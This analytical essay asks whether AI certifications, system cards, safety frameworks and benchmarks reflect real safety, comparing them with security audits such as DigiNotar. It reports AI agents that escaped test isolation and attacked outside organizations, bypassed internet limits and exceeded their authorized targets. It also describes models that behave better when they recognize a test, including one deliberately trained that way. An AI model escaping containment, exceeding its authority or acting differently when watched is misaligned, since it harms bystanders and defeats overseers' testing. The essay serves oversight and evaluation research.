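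A large number of tests can seem more reassuring than it is. KPMG's certified agent went through more than 900 technical tests, and KPMG reported that they found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. Even if none of 900 tests produced a serious failure and the tests resembled ordinary use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300, because an agent with that rate would pass all 900 about 5 percent of the time (0.9967^900 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a week would fail seriously about 33 times a week. An attacker poses a greater risk than ordinary use because he keeps trying things that the tests didn't include.

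The weak point of AIUC-1 is its scope. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what to submit for certification. Schellman says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but a vendor in a hurry has a reason to start with the least risky. For example, a shop with one agent that issues refunds and another that tells customers the opening hours could certify only the second and truthfully advertise that it has an AIUC-1 certified agent.

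The requirements also vary in depth. Zeltser, a security executive, points to two of the six areas, safety and society, where documents alone can satisfy a requirement. The society controls are supposed to keep agents from helping with cyberattacks or threats to national security. So the harms that most concern AI safety researchers fall partly in areas where paperwork can be enough.

AIUC writes the standard, helps clients prepare, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors, and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Accountants' independence rules would forbid part of this. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor and does no consulting on the side, which is a fair defense of Schellman. But AIUC runs the technical tests and does some of the repair work that comes before them.

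AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. This is a better answer than most certifiers could give; TRUSTe, for example, paid nothing when a member turned out to be a spammer. But an insurer learns fastest about frequent, small claims. If agents often issue wrong refunds, AIUC will see it in the claims within months and tighten the tests. A rare disaster may produce no claims for years, and the policy may not cover victims who aren't party to the contract. I expect the incentive to work well for errors like wrong refunds and badly for national security risks.

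This arrangement is quickly gaining acceptance. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that runs a public registry of cloud and AI providers, announced that listed companies could add an AIUC-1 "Trustmark" to their entries. A public registry improves on SOC 2, whose reports outsiders can't read. However, the alliance contributed to the standard, so its endorsement isn't fully independent. A mark beside a company's name also doesn't show which agent passed, which is the first thing a buyer needs to know.

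In October, the AICPA joined in. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. It is still in a pilot phase, and full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy.

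The combination makes sense for a buyer, who could get the accountant's view of the service together with the results of attacks on the agent. It might also apply the accountants' independence rules to AIUC's several roles, though that depends on terms not yet tested in the pilot. "Business risk" covers the harm an agent might do to the company that uses it. Harm to anyone else counts only if it could lead to a lawsuit or press coverage.

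### System cards

Nobody certifies a system card. The developer tests its own model before release, sometimes invites outsiders to test it too, and chooses what to publish. The card usually reports tests for dangerous abilities (such as hacking or helping to make weapons) and for bad behavior, and describes the safeguards.

Yet system cards disclose dangers that a vendor with SOC 2 certification would not volunteer about its own product. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated a launch as "High" risk for cyberattacks for the first time, as a precaution.

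People tend to believe a statement that hurts the person making it, and they are usually right to. But a company that says its model is dangerously capable is also saying that it is capable, and some customers will read that as advertising. Results about misbehavior are harder to explain as advertising, because reporting that a model ignored its instructions doesn't help sell it.

The developer also judges its own test results. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. That may well be correct, but the company wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided whether the model had crossed it. Crossing it would have brought heavier obligations. Readers with the right expertise can dispute the evidence in the card, but they can't see any evidence the company left out.

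Outside testers help with this, though they publish on their own schedule. On September 28, 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an early version. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

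AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the figure overstates what an ordinary customer would encounter. It may be a better guide to what could happen inside a developer's test environment, where staff sometimes switch the filters off too.

The three gaps apply to system cards with little adjustment:

- **Scope.** A card describes a model that the developer is releasing. Developers use new models internally first, and some models never come out, so the public may never read a card for them.
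- **Date.** The developer tests the model before launch, and customers may later use it with different tools and different safeguards.
- **Depth.** The tests find only what the testers thought to look for in the time they had, and a model may behave better if it notices the test.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is useful because outsiders can later compare it with what the developer did. If a developer promises to put certain protections in place before releasing a dangerous model, then releases one without them, anyone can point to the promise. But the developer can also rewrite the promise, whereas a shop can't amend the payment card standard in the week before its assessment.

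Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Version 3.0 is built around roadmaps for future safety work and regular reports on risk. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), it also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the company's purpose in its title.

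A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may not make the world safer. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure was also worth less than it seemed, so the weaker version may be more honest.

The new rule is much harder to check, however. Under the old one, an outsider had to show that a model was dangerous, that its safeguards were inadequate and that development continued anyway, which was already difficult. Now she also has to know whether Anthropic had a significant lead at the time, and the company knows far more about that than she does. If Anthropic trains a risky model without good safeguards, it can say that a competitor was close behind. That makes the commitment about as hard to refute as the security advice that Herley criticized.

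OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a different kind of gap. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version, it said that models rated "High" must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and that only models rated "Critical", the level above, also need them during development. This rule alone would therefore not stop OpenAI from testing a model rated High for hacking inside the company without those safeguards.

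### The incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and had meant to isolate them from the outside world and from each other.

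METR published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they were mostly trying to learn how the test would score them.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into the systems of three real organizations during evaluations that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest breach was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

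On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

The harm arose while the companies were testing and training their models, before any customer was involved. The documents described above are little help with harm at that stage. An AIUC-1 assessment covers an agent that a company has deployed, and a SOC 2 report covers the service that customers use. Both exist to protect customers, but Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, not as a customer of OpenAI.

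These incidents were not breaches of certification. Thieves stole card numbers from Heartland, which held a certificate for protecting them. OpenAI had said publicly in February that it was treating one of its models as a high risk for hacking, and had promised safeguards before release, but neither statement was a guarantee that its internal tests would stay contained. The incidents would show that a certificate had failed only if one had covered the test environments.

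Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate comes nearest to covering its incidents, because it concerns how an organization manages AI and could in principle include how Anthropic runs evaluations. Even if it did, the auditor would have confirmed that Anthropic had a procedure for setting up tests safely, and staff could follow that procedure most of the time and still configure one test badly. If Anthropic learned from the mistake and changed the procedure, the management system would be working as the standard intends, even though the mistake had already affected the three organizations.

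To a security auditor, this was a rather ordinary failure. Keeping one set of machines from reaching another is among the oldest security controls, and payment card assessors check it too. Someone could have checked the isolation of these test environments the same way, by trying to get out of them. That would have been harder than usual because the AI systems inside were skilled at hacking and were also trying to get out. But it wasn't done mainly because no outsider had been asked to do it.

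The companies deserve some credit for disclosure, though not equally. Hugging Face made the July attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. OpenAI did let METR investigate and published its own technical report. Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary, since none of the three organizations seems to have announced anything first. But it came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, which may have prompted Anthropic to go back through its older tests.

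The number of incidents developers disclose is an unreliable way to compare them. A developer that discloses four incidents may be more careless than one that discloses none, or it may have found them because it checked its logs. Customers who simply count incidents will penalize developers for checking their logs. Fines are an unreliable way to compare power companies that report their own violations for the same reason.

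### Acts that cost something

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Feffer and colleagues could not find a decision of this sort in the public record in 2024, but there is now at least one reported case.

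The cancelled release is better evidence about OpenAI than any system card, for the same reason that a certificate is good evidence only when bad vendors can't get one. Suppose half of all developers have a safety process that governs their releases, and half have one for show. Both kinds publish system cards, so a card leaves the chance that a developer's process is real at 50 percent. Now suppose a model does badly in its tests. Developers with a real process cancel the release 60 percent of the time, and the others 5 percent, because cancelling means giving up revenue and letting rivals get ahead. A customer who sees a cancellation should now put the chance that the process is real at about 92 percent (60 out of 65).

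The calculation assumes that only a sincere developer would have much reason to cancel, and in September 2026 that was doubtful. OpenAI was under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a US senator, its agents had attacked another company, and the White House accord on AI controls was a day away. Businesses might also have refused to buy an agent that exceeds its authority. If a developer with a sham process would have cancelled 30 percent of the time under that pressure, the chance that a developer who cancels is sincere drops to about 67 percent (60 out of 90). A customer could still learn more from the cancellation than from a document.

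Pauses in training are weaker evidence than a cancelled release, though they can cost as much. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). After the September incident, it said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models when they had access to tools. Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These accounts may be true, but outsiders can't confirm that a training run was paused in the way they can confirm that a model hasn't been released.

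A delayed product isn't enough evidence by itself, either. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Software is late for many reasons, and citing safety makes a company look good. The report about OpenAI is more convincing because it included a specific, embarrassing test failure.

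Even a sincere cancellation is only one decision about one model. Customers did not get GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model had already been running inside OpenAI, where the July attack began. Canceling a release protects would-be users, but it doesn't protect a bystander like Hugging Face unless the company also restricts what the model can reach during internal work.

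## Does the comparison hold?

A shopper who saw a TRUSTe seal and a store that hired Heartland both relied on a sign of safety without being able to check what lay behind it. Readers of a system card may be in the same position. Put as an argument, the precedent from security has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot see the property that matters.
2. What is easy to show costs less than the property itself.
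3. The assessed company chooses or limits its assessor.
4. Failures come too late, or too rarely, to correct the signal.

If all four are true of AI, visible safety work will drift away from actual safety, and people will trust it more than they should.

The first two conditions aren't enough on their own. Diners can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, and clean tablecloths cost less than a clean kitchen. But in many cities the health inspector works for the city, and a customer who eats a bad oyster usually knows by the next day. A restaurant that spends only on tablecloths will soon be caught.

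### What outsiders can see

AI models look easier to inspect than most of what security auditors deal with. A hospital can't freely inspect its payroll vendor's data center, but anyone with an account can question a chatbot at length. For *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), five independent researchers ran safety tests over the internet on up to 22 models from nine developers. Outside researchers could not have tested Heartland's payment network that way.

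That access covers only released models, so outsiders can't reach the models a developer keeps for its own use or the test environments where the 2026 incidents began. They also can't look inside the leading closed models, because the developers don't share the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, concludes that no mechanism exists to confidently verify the companies' safety and security claims. The companies have since promised to hire auditors.

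An AI model may have a serious flaw that nobody at the company that made it knows about, because developers train a model's behavior instead of writing it line by line. The owner of a lemon, by contrast, knows that his car is bad, and a spammer knows that he sends spam. Lawsuits and fines work well on sellers who hide what they know. They can push a developer to search harder for flaws, but they can't make it reveal one it hasn't found.

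### What is cheap to show

A website could buy a seal for less than it would cost to behave well. An AI developer can appear safer for even less money if its scores on safety tests rise automatically whenever it builds a more capable model.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in general ability as advances in safety. In *Safetywashing*, they measured how often this happens with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule.

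Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They then found the single scale that best captured the differences between the models (the first principal component). They used each model's position on this scale, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, as its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

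| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people of different groups alike | 0.33 |
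| Human jailbreaks | Resisting known tricks for getting harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

By one count, scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. On TruthfulQA, the amount of computing power used to train a model predicted its ranking slightly better than its capability score did.

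The table also shows that knowing moral norms is different from acting on them. More capable models were better at recognizing these norms, but they were also more likely to flatter the user.

Designing a benchmark carefully doesn't prevent its misuse. The bias test BBQ includes easy questions, whose answers are in the text, for comparison with the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Scores on the easy questions mostly reflect general ability (a correlation of 0.77), yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to public relations and partly to researchers who want safety grants or whose work is labeled "safety" because of their team.

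A developer could fairly reply that customers are better off with a more truthful model, whatever made it truthful, and Ren and colleagues' results don't contradict this. But the developer would have got the higher score anyway by building a larger model, so the score isn't evidence of extra work on safety. Making a model larger also makes it more useful to someone building a weapon, and a company that advertises only its TruthfulQA score leaves that out.

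Later results are more mixed. Wang and colleagues compared four benchmarks for AI agents, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. More capable models did better at ordinary customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the researchers expanded the panel from 21 models to 40, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, but the data are insufficient to tell whether the change is real. Another correlation went from −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with eighteen. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their moderate correlations also deserve some caution, although those above 0.8 are unlikely to disappear.

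Wang and colleagues also found scores that a developer could get without any safety. One benchmark, R-Judge, requires a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

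AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score among 18 models, though it is a small model that correctly recognized only 4 percent of harmless records on R-Judge. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, so a developer could choose whichever one made its model look best.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only risks that researchers had defined in advance. In 79 percent, the main result was a pass rate, which says little about how much harm to expect. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of requests for sexual content. But requests of the second kind are far more common in real use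 (5.93 percent of the total, against 0.05 percent). Multiplying each failure rate by how common the request is gives about one failure in 90,000 requests for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The study's table prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

Real safety work can still show up in test results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than gains in general ability would predict. Customers can learn more from a benchmark on which bigger models do no better by default, such as one for jailbreak resistance, because a developer whose large model does well on it probably had to work at it.

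### Who limits the assessor

Some AI assessors are more independent than the certifiers that websites and payment processors hired. AISI is part of the British government, and its report on GPT-6 Astra was not promotional. A certifier that earns a fee for every certificate has little reason to withhold one, but some AI evaluators have declined to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model. The model had said so often that it seemed to be in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

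But even an independent assessor depends on the developer for access. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which covers the risk that the model might secretly work against people's interests. Anthropic based its conclusions partly on studies of the model's internal workings and on monitoring of its use inside the company. METR had only public evidence and what Anthropic shared, and could not collect the rest itself.

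Outsiders who test without an invitation face legal risks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses "safe harbor" rules to protect researchers who act in good faith. Invited auditors also have no settled methods to follow. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked developing auditing protocols seventh among the most important tasks in AI security. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such assessments. They helped design the interviews, so the ranking is weak evidence of how urgent the task is. It is better evidence that the protocols don't exist yet, since a company with protocols to sell would have had good reason to mention them.

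So the assessed company no longer always chooses the assessor, but it still decides most of what the assessor can see.

### How soon failures come to light

In 2026, AI developers got faster feedback than Heartland did. Outside investigators published their findings on the July attack on Hugging Face by the end of August. Intruders had been inside Heartland's network for about a year before the company announced the breach.

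That kind of feedback depends on somebody noticing the harm. Hugging Face had staff who could see that something was wrong. If a model doing safety research for its developer quietly did the work badly, there might be no victim to complain.

The most serious failures may also be too rare to learn from. Suppose every new frontier model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, which most people would find intolerable. The chance of no disaster in 60 releases is about 55 percent (0.99^60). If the risk is ten times lower, that chance is about 94 percent. A clean record is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk is low.

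The premises hold well enough to expect some drift between visible safety work and actual safety. It is less clear that people trust the visible work too much. Edelman had some evidence that customers still trusted website seals. System cards have more skeptical readers, including journalists and researchers who often criticize them in detail within days. Purchasing managers who file the card unread may still trust it too much, but there is no good measurement of how many do this.

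### When a model recognizes a test

A firewall works the same way whether or not an auditor is watching, though the staff may work harder during an audit. An AI model might behave better during a test, because it can sometimes recognize one from what it reads. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they have measured it in several ways since 2025.

One way to measure whether a model can recognize tests is to show it transcripts and ask whether each came from a test or real use. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 conversations from 61 sources and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

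In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) summarized that result and improved the method. They chose the questions that worked best for each model and collected 746 newer conversations, including tests from recent system cards. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model in the study scored highest for that company, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

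These scores measure what models can do when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Style also affected the results. In one experiment, every model was more inclined to rate a conversation as real use if a Claude model had written the replies, and the writer's identity explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent as it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of each of six models with public weights that separated tests from ordinary conversations better than chance (an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the network). Yet on an honesty benchmark,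 at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion, and the strength of the internal pattern barely helped predict which answers would contain one. The pattern may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, which differs from that of ordinary chat.

Recognizing tests matters little for safety if models behave the same way regardless. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in compliance between when they thought they were observed and when they didn't. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that voicing suspicion of a test had a limited effect on what models did. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being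 tested. The model then became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. At least one leading model therefore seems to have passed some tests partly because it recognized them.

A model that recognizes it is in a simulation may misbehave because nothing it does there has consequences, so a failed test may also exaggerate the danger.

GPT-6 Astra shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make a passing result weaker evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. That may be a real improvement. But according to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than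 Sol did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Running more tests doesn't help much if the model recognizes them all in the same way. If each test catches a dangerous model one time in five and the misses are independent, ten tests would miss it only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). But if the tests miss because four in five dangerous models recognize tests of this kind and behave well, those models would pass all ten, and the chance of missing a dangerous model would stay near 80 percent.

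### No known control

When Heartland's assessor looked for SQL injection flaws, the industry already knew what a safe web form looked like, and the assessor's job was to check whether Heartland had one. No one has an agreed method for showing that a model's goals are safe, so an auditor has no comparable standard to check against. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks a developer should settle beforehand whether a model that passed every test for a property would have that property. If not, the developer needs better tests.

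Without a checklist to meet, a developer has to argue its case. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 makes four main claims. The first is based on experience with earlier models and on what the training rewarded. The second is that Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and the third is that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. The fourth is that the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm very difficult, given the company's security and monitoring.

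Two of these claims depend on what the model can't do, so they will weaken as models improve. Firewall certificates also go out of date, but a firewall doesn't get better at fooling its testers, as a model might. The claim about monitoring is closer to ordinary security because an auditor can check whether the monitors are running and whether they catch a planted violation.

### No second chance

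Banks can cancel stolen card numbers. Heartland was back on Visa's list within weeks of its breach, and other processors could learn from what happened. If a model helped somebody release a dangerous virus, there might be no chance to recover or learn from it. People disagree about how likely that is, but even a small chance weakens an argument from experience, because we would have to go through the disaster to get the experience that corrects the mistake.

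AI developers therefore have to learn from smaller failures, such as agents that break into other companies' systems without doing lasting damage. But companies can more easily hide small failures, and small failures are a poor guide if the large ones would arise in a different way. For example, a developer that fixes its network isolation after July 2026 has learned little about whether its model would help make a weapon.

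### What is easier in AI

So many shops take cards that most never see an auditor, but only six companies signed the White House accord. A government could afford a permanent team at each AI developer within its jurisdiction. Having so few companies also leaves auditors with very few clients.

The leading developers also attract more scrutiny than a payroll vendor ever will, and anyone can read their system cards. But public attention concentrates on the most famous models, so a lesser-known developer with a similar model may get much less of it.

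Perhaps the most useful difference is that an AI evaluator, unlike a card assessor, can run experiments, such as giving the same model the same task a thousand times and counting the failures. Evaluators can also test the benchmarks themselves, and Li and colleagues designed a method to measure how easily models recognize a benchmark as a test. On some benchmarks, three leading models together gave an average rating above 0.83 on a scale where 1 means "certainly a test". If developers published that figure beside each safety result, readers would know which passes to discount.

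This would not cost much, but it would show only that a result is doubtful. Somebody would still have to build a test that the model can't recognize.

### Two labs

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, hold the same certificates, and their system cards report the same scores on the same tests. Alder's model behaves well wherever people use it, while Birch's behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Nobody at Birch knows this, so its managers are as sincere as Alder's.

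Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the problem. Call the two possibilities θ (good everywhere) and θ′ (good only in tests), and let D be everything that the tests record. If both kinds of model would produce the same results with the same probability, then P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′). By Bayes' rule, the odds after the tests are:

P(θ | D) ÷ P(θ′ | D) = P(θ) ÷ P(θ′)

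These are the odds a customer started with, and adding more tests doesn't change them if the model recognizes the new tests too.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signaled an evaluation, and less reliably when the prompt only implied one. He built the flaw in deliberately, so his experiment shows that such a model can exist but doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. He doesn't dismiss tests, which can still catch models that misbehave openly and measure behavior under known conditions.

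To tell Alder from Birch, an investigator needs evidence that would come out differently for their two models. Realistic tests might provide it, and *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) mentions that OpenAI and AISI have both worked on them. One technique takes a real conversation, deletes the last reply and has the new model write it. The earlier replies still come from another model, so Birch's model might notice something odd. Li and colleagues found that the other model's style kept affecting how test-like the conversation seemed even after they replaced nine messages.

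Records of real use avoid that problem. If Birch's model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a thorough search of a million records should turn up about 100 cases. But someone has to recognize the misbehavior in each one, and customers may not want anyone to read their conversations. The search also happens after the release, when the harm has already begun.

An investigator with access to a model's weights can use a technique called steering. The investigator compares the model's internal activity when a prompt says that it is talking to a real user and when a prompt says that it is talking to an evaluator, then pushes the activity toward the "real user" side during a test. Alder's model should behave much as before, while Birch's should start to misbehave. Steering can also damage a model. When Heidari and colleagues steered too hard, one model returned empty answers. The investigator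 would therefore also need to push both models equally hard in a random direction, to see how much of the change comes from the damage.

The investigator would also need to know how often the method works. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can study it. One model adds type hints to its Python code when it thinks it is being tested, but not when it thinks it is in real use. Steering it toward real use made it add them less, which is some evidence that the method can find behavior that depends on recognizing a test.

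Suppose that in trials like these a method flags seven out of ten models with a planted flaw and one in ten good ones. The investigator knows that exactly one of the two labs has a bad model but not which, and the method flags only Birch's. This result has a probability of 63 percent (0.7 × 0.9) if Birch's model is the bad one and 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3) if Alder's is. The odds that Birch has the bad model are therefore 21 to 1, even though the two labs have identical certificates and system cards.

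The seven-in-ten figure comes from flaws that researchers planted, and a flaw that arose during ordinary training might be harder to find. If the method caught only two in ten of those, the odds would fall to about 2 to 1 (0.2 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.8). Both labs would also have to let the investigator work on their weights.

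## How security made protection easier to check

Outsiders once needed the cooperation of web security companies to check them, much as an investigator would need Alder's or Birch's. After one of the web security companies failed in 2011, the industry found a way to check the others without their cooperation.

### DigiNotar

When a browser opens a secure page, the website presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. This kind of certificate covers only the site's identity, not how well its owner protects it. A certificate authority, or issuer, checks that the applicant controls the name and then signs the file.

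According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, browsers accepted certificates from about 600 issuers in 2011, and any of them could issue one for any website. A bank that chose a careful issuer was no safer, because a careless one could still give an impostor a certificate for the bank's website. Websites therefore had little reason to choose carefully.

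DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates. On November 1, 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's system for managing certificate issuance met two European standards. The certification was valid for three years, with yearly checks.

An intruder was inside DigiNotar's network by June 17, 2011, and created at least 531 false certificates for names such as Google, Facebook and the CIA. With a false certificate for Google, an attacker who can redirect a user's traffic can pose as Gmail and read the user's email. In August, DigiNotar's records showed checks on a false Google certificate from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99 percent of them in Iran. ENISA treats this number as only an indication of how many people were affected, since not every browser makes such checks and an attacker could block or fake them.

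Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, describes what his security firm, Fox-IT, found when DigiNotar hired it to investigate. The servers his team investigated had no antivirus protection, and the software on the public web servers was out of date. One weak password gave access to every server that issued certificates. Those servers stood in a room shielded even against electronic eavesdropping, which could have impressed an auditor who inspected it, but there were strong signs that anyone on the company's management network could reach them.

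The audit probably wasn't deep enough, since weaknesses this basic are unlikely to have all appeared in the seven and a half months between the audit certificate and the break-in. That September, a participant in a discussion hosted by Mozilla (2011), which makes the Firefox browser, quoted an audit opinion that DigiNotar had maintained effective controls over its keys and asked whether Mozilla would continue to accept PricewaterhouseCoopers' reports.

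Nobody could list all the false certificates, because the intruder had deleted some of the records. When a browser checked a certificate that DigiNotar had no record of, DigiNotar's server returned "good", as the technical rules of the time allowed. The only remedy was for browser makers to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the company went bankrupt.

### Public logs

DigiNotar's failure prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public records that Google engineers started. The Certificate Transparency project describes how it works:

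1. A website's owner asks an issuer for a certificate, and the issuer checks that the applicant controls the name.
2. The issuer makes a draft certificate, which browsers will not accept, and sends it to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed and dated receipt. The receipt commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The issuer puts the receipts into the final certificate.
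5. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate that has fewer than two receipts.
6. Monitoring services search the logs and alert website owners to new certificates for their names.

Log operators can't quietly remove an entry, because each log uses a Merkle tree. Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each one, then a hash of each pair, then a final hash of the two pairs, and signs the final hash. Changing any certificate would change the final hash. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of D and the hash of the A–B pair, and anyone can recompute the final hash. For a log of a billion certificates, about 30 hashes are enough.

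The system lets people who know the answer do the checking. An auditor at DigiNotar would have struggled to tell whether a certificate for Google was genuine, but Google knows which certificates it ordered.

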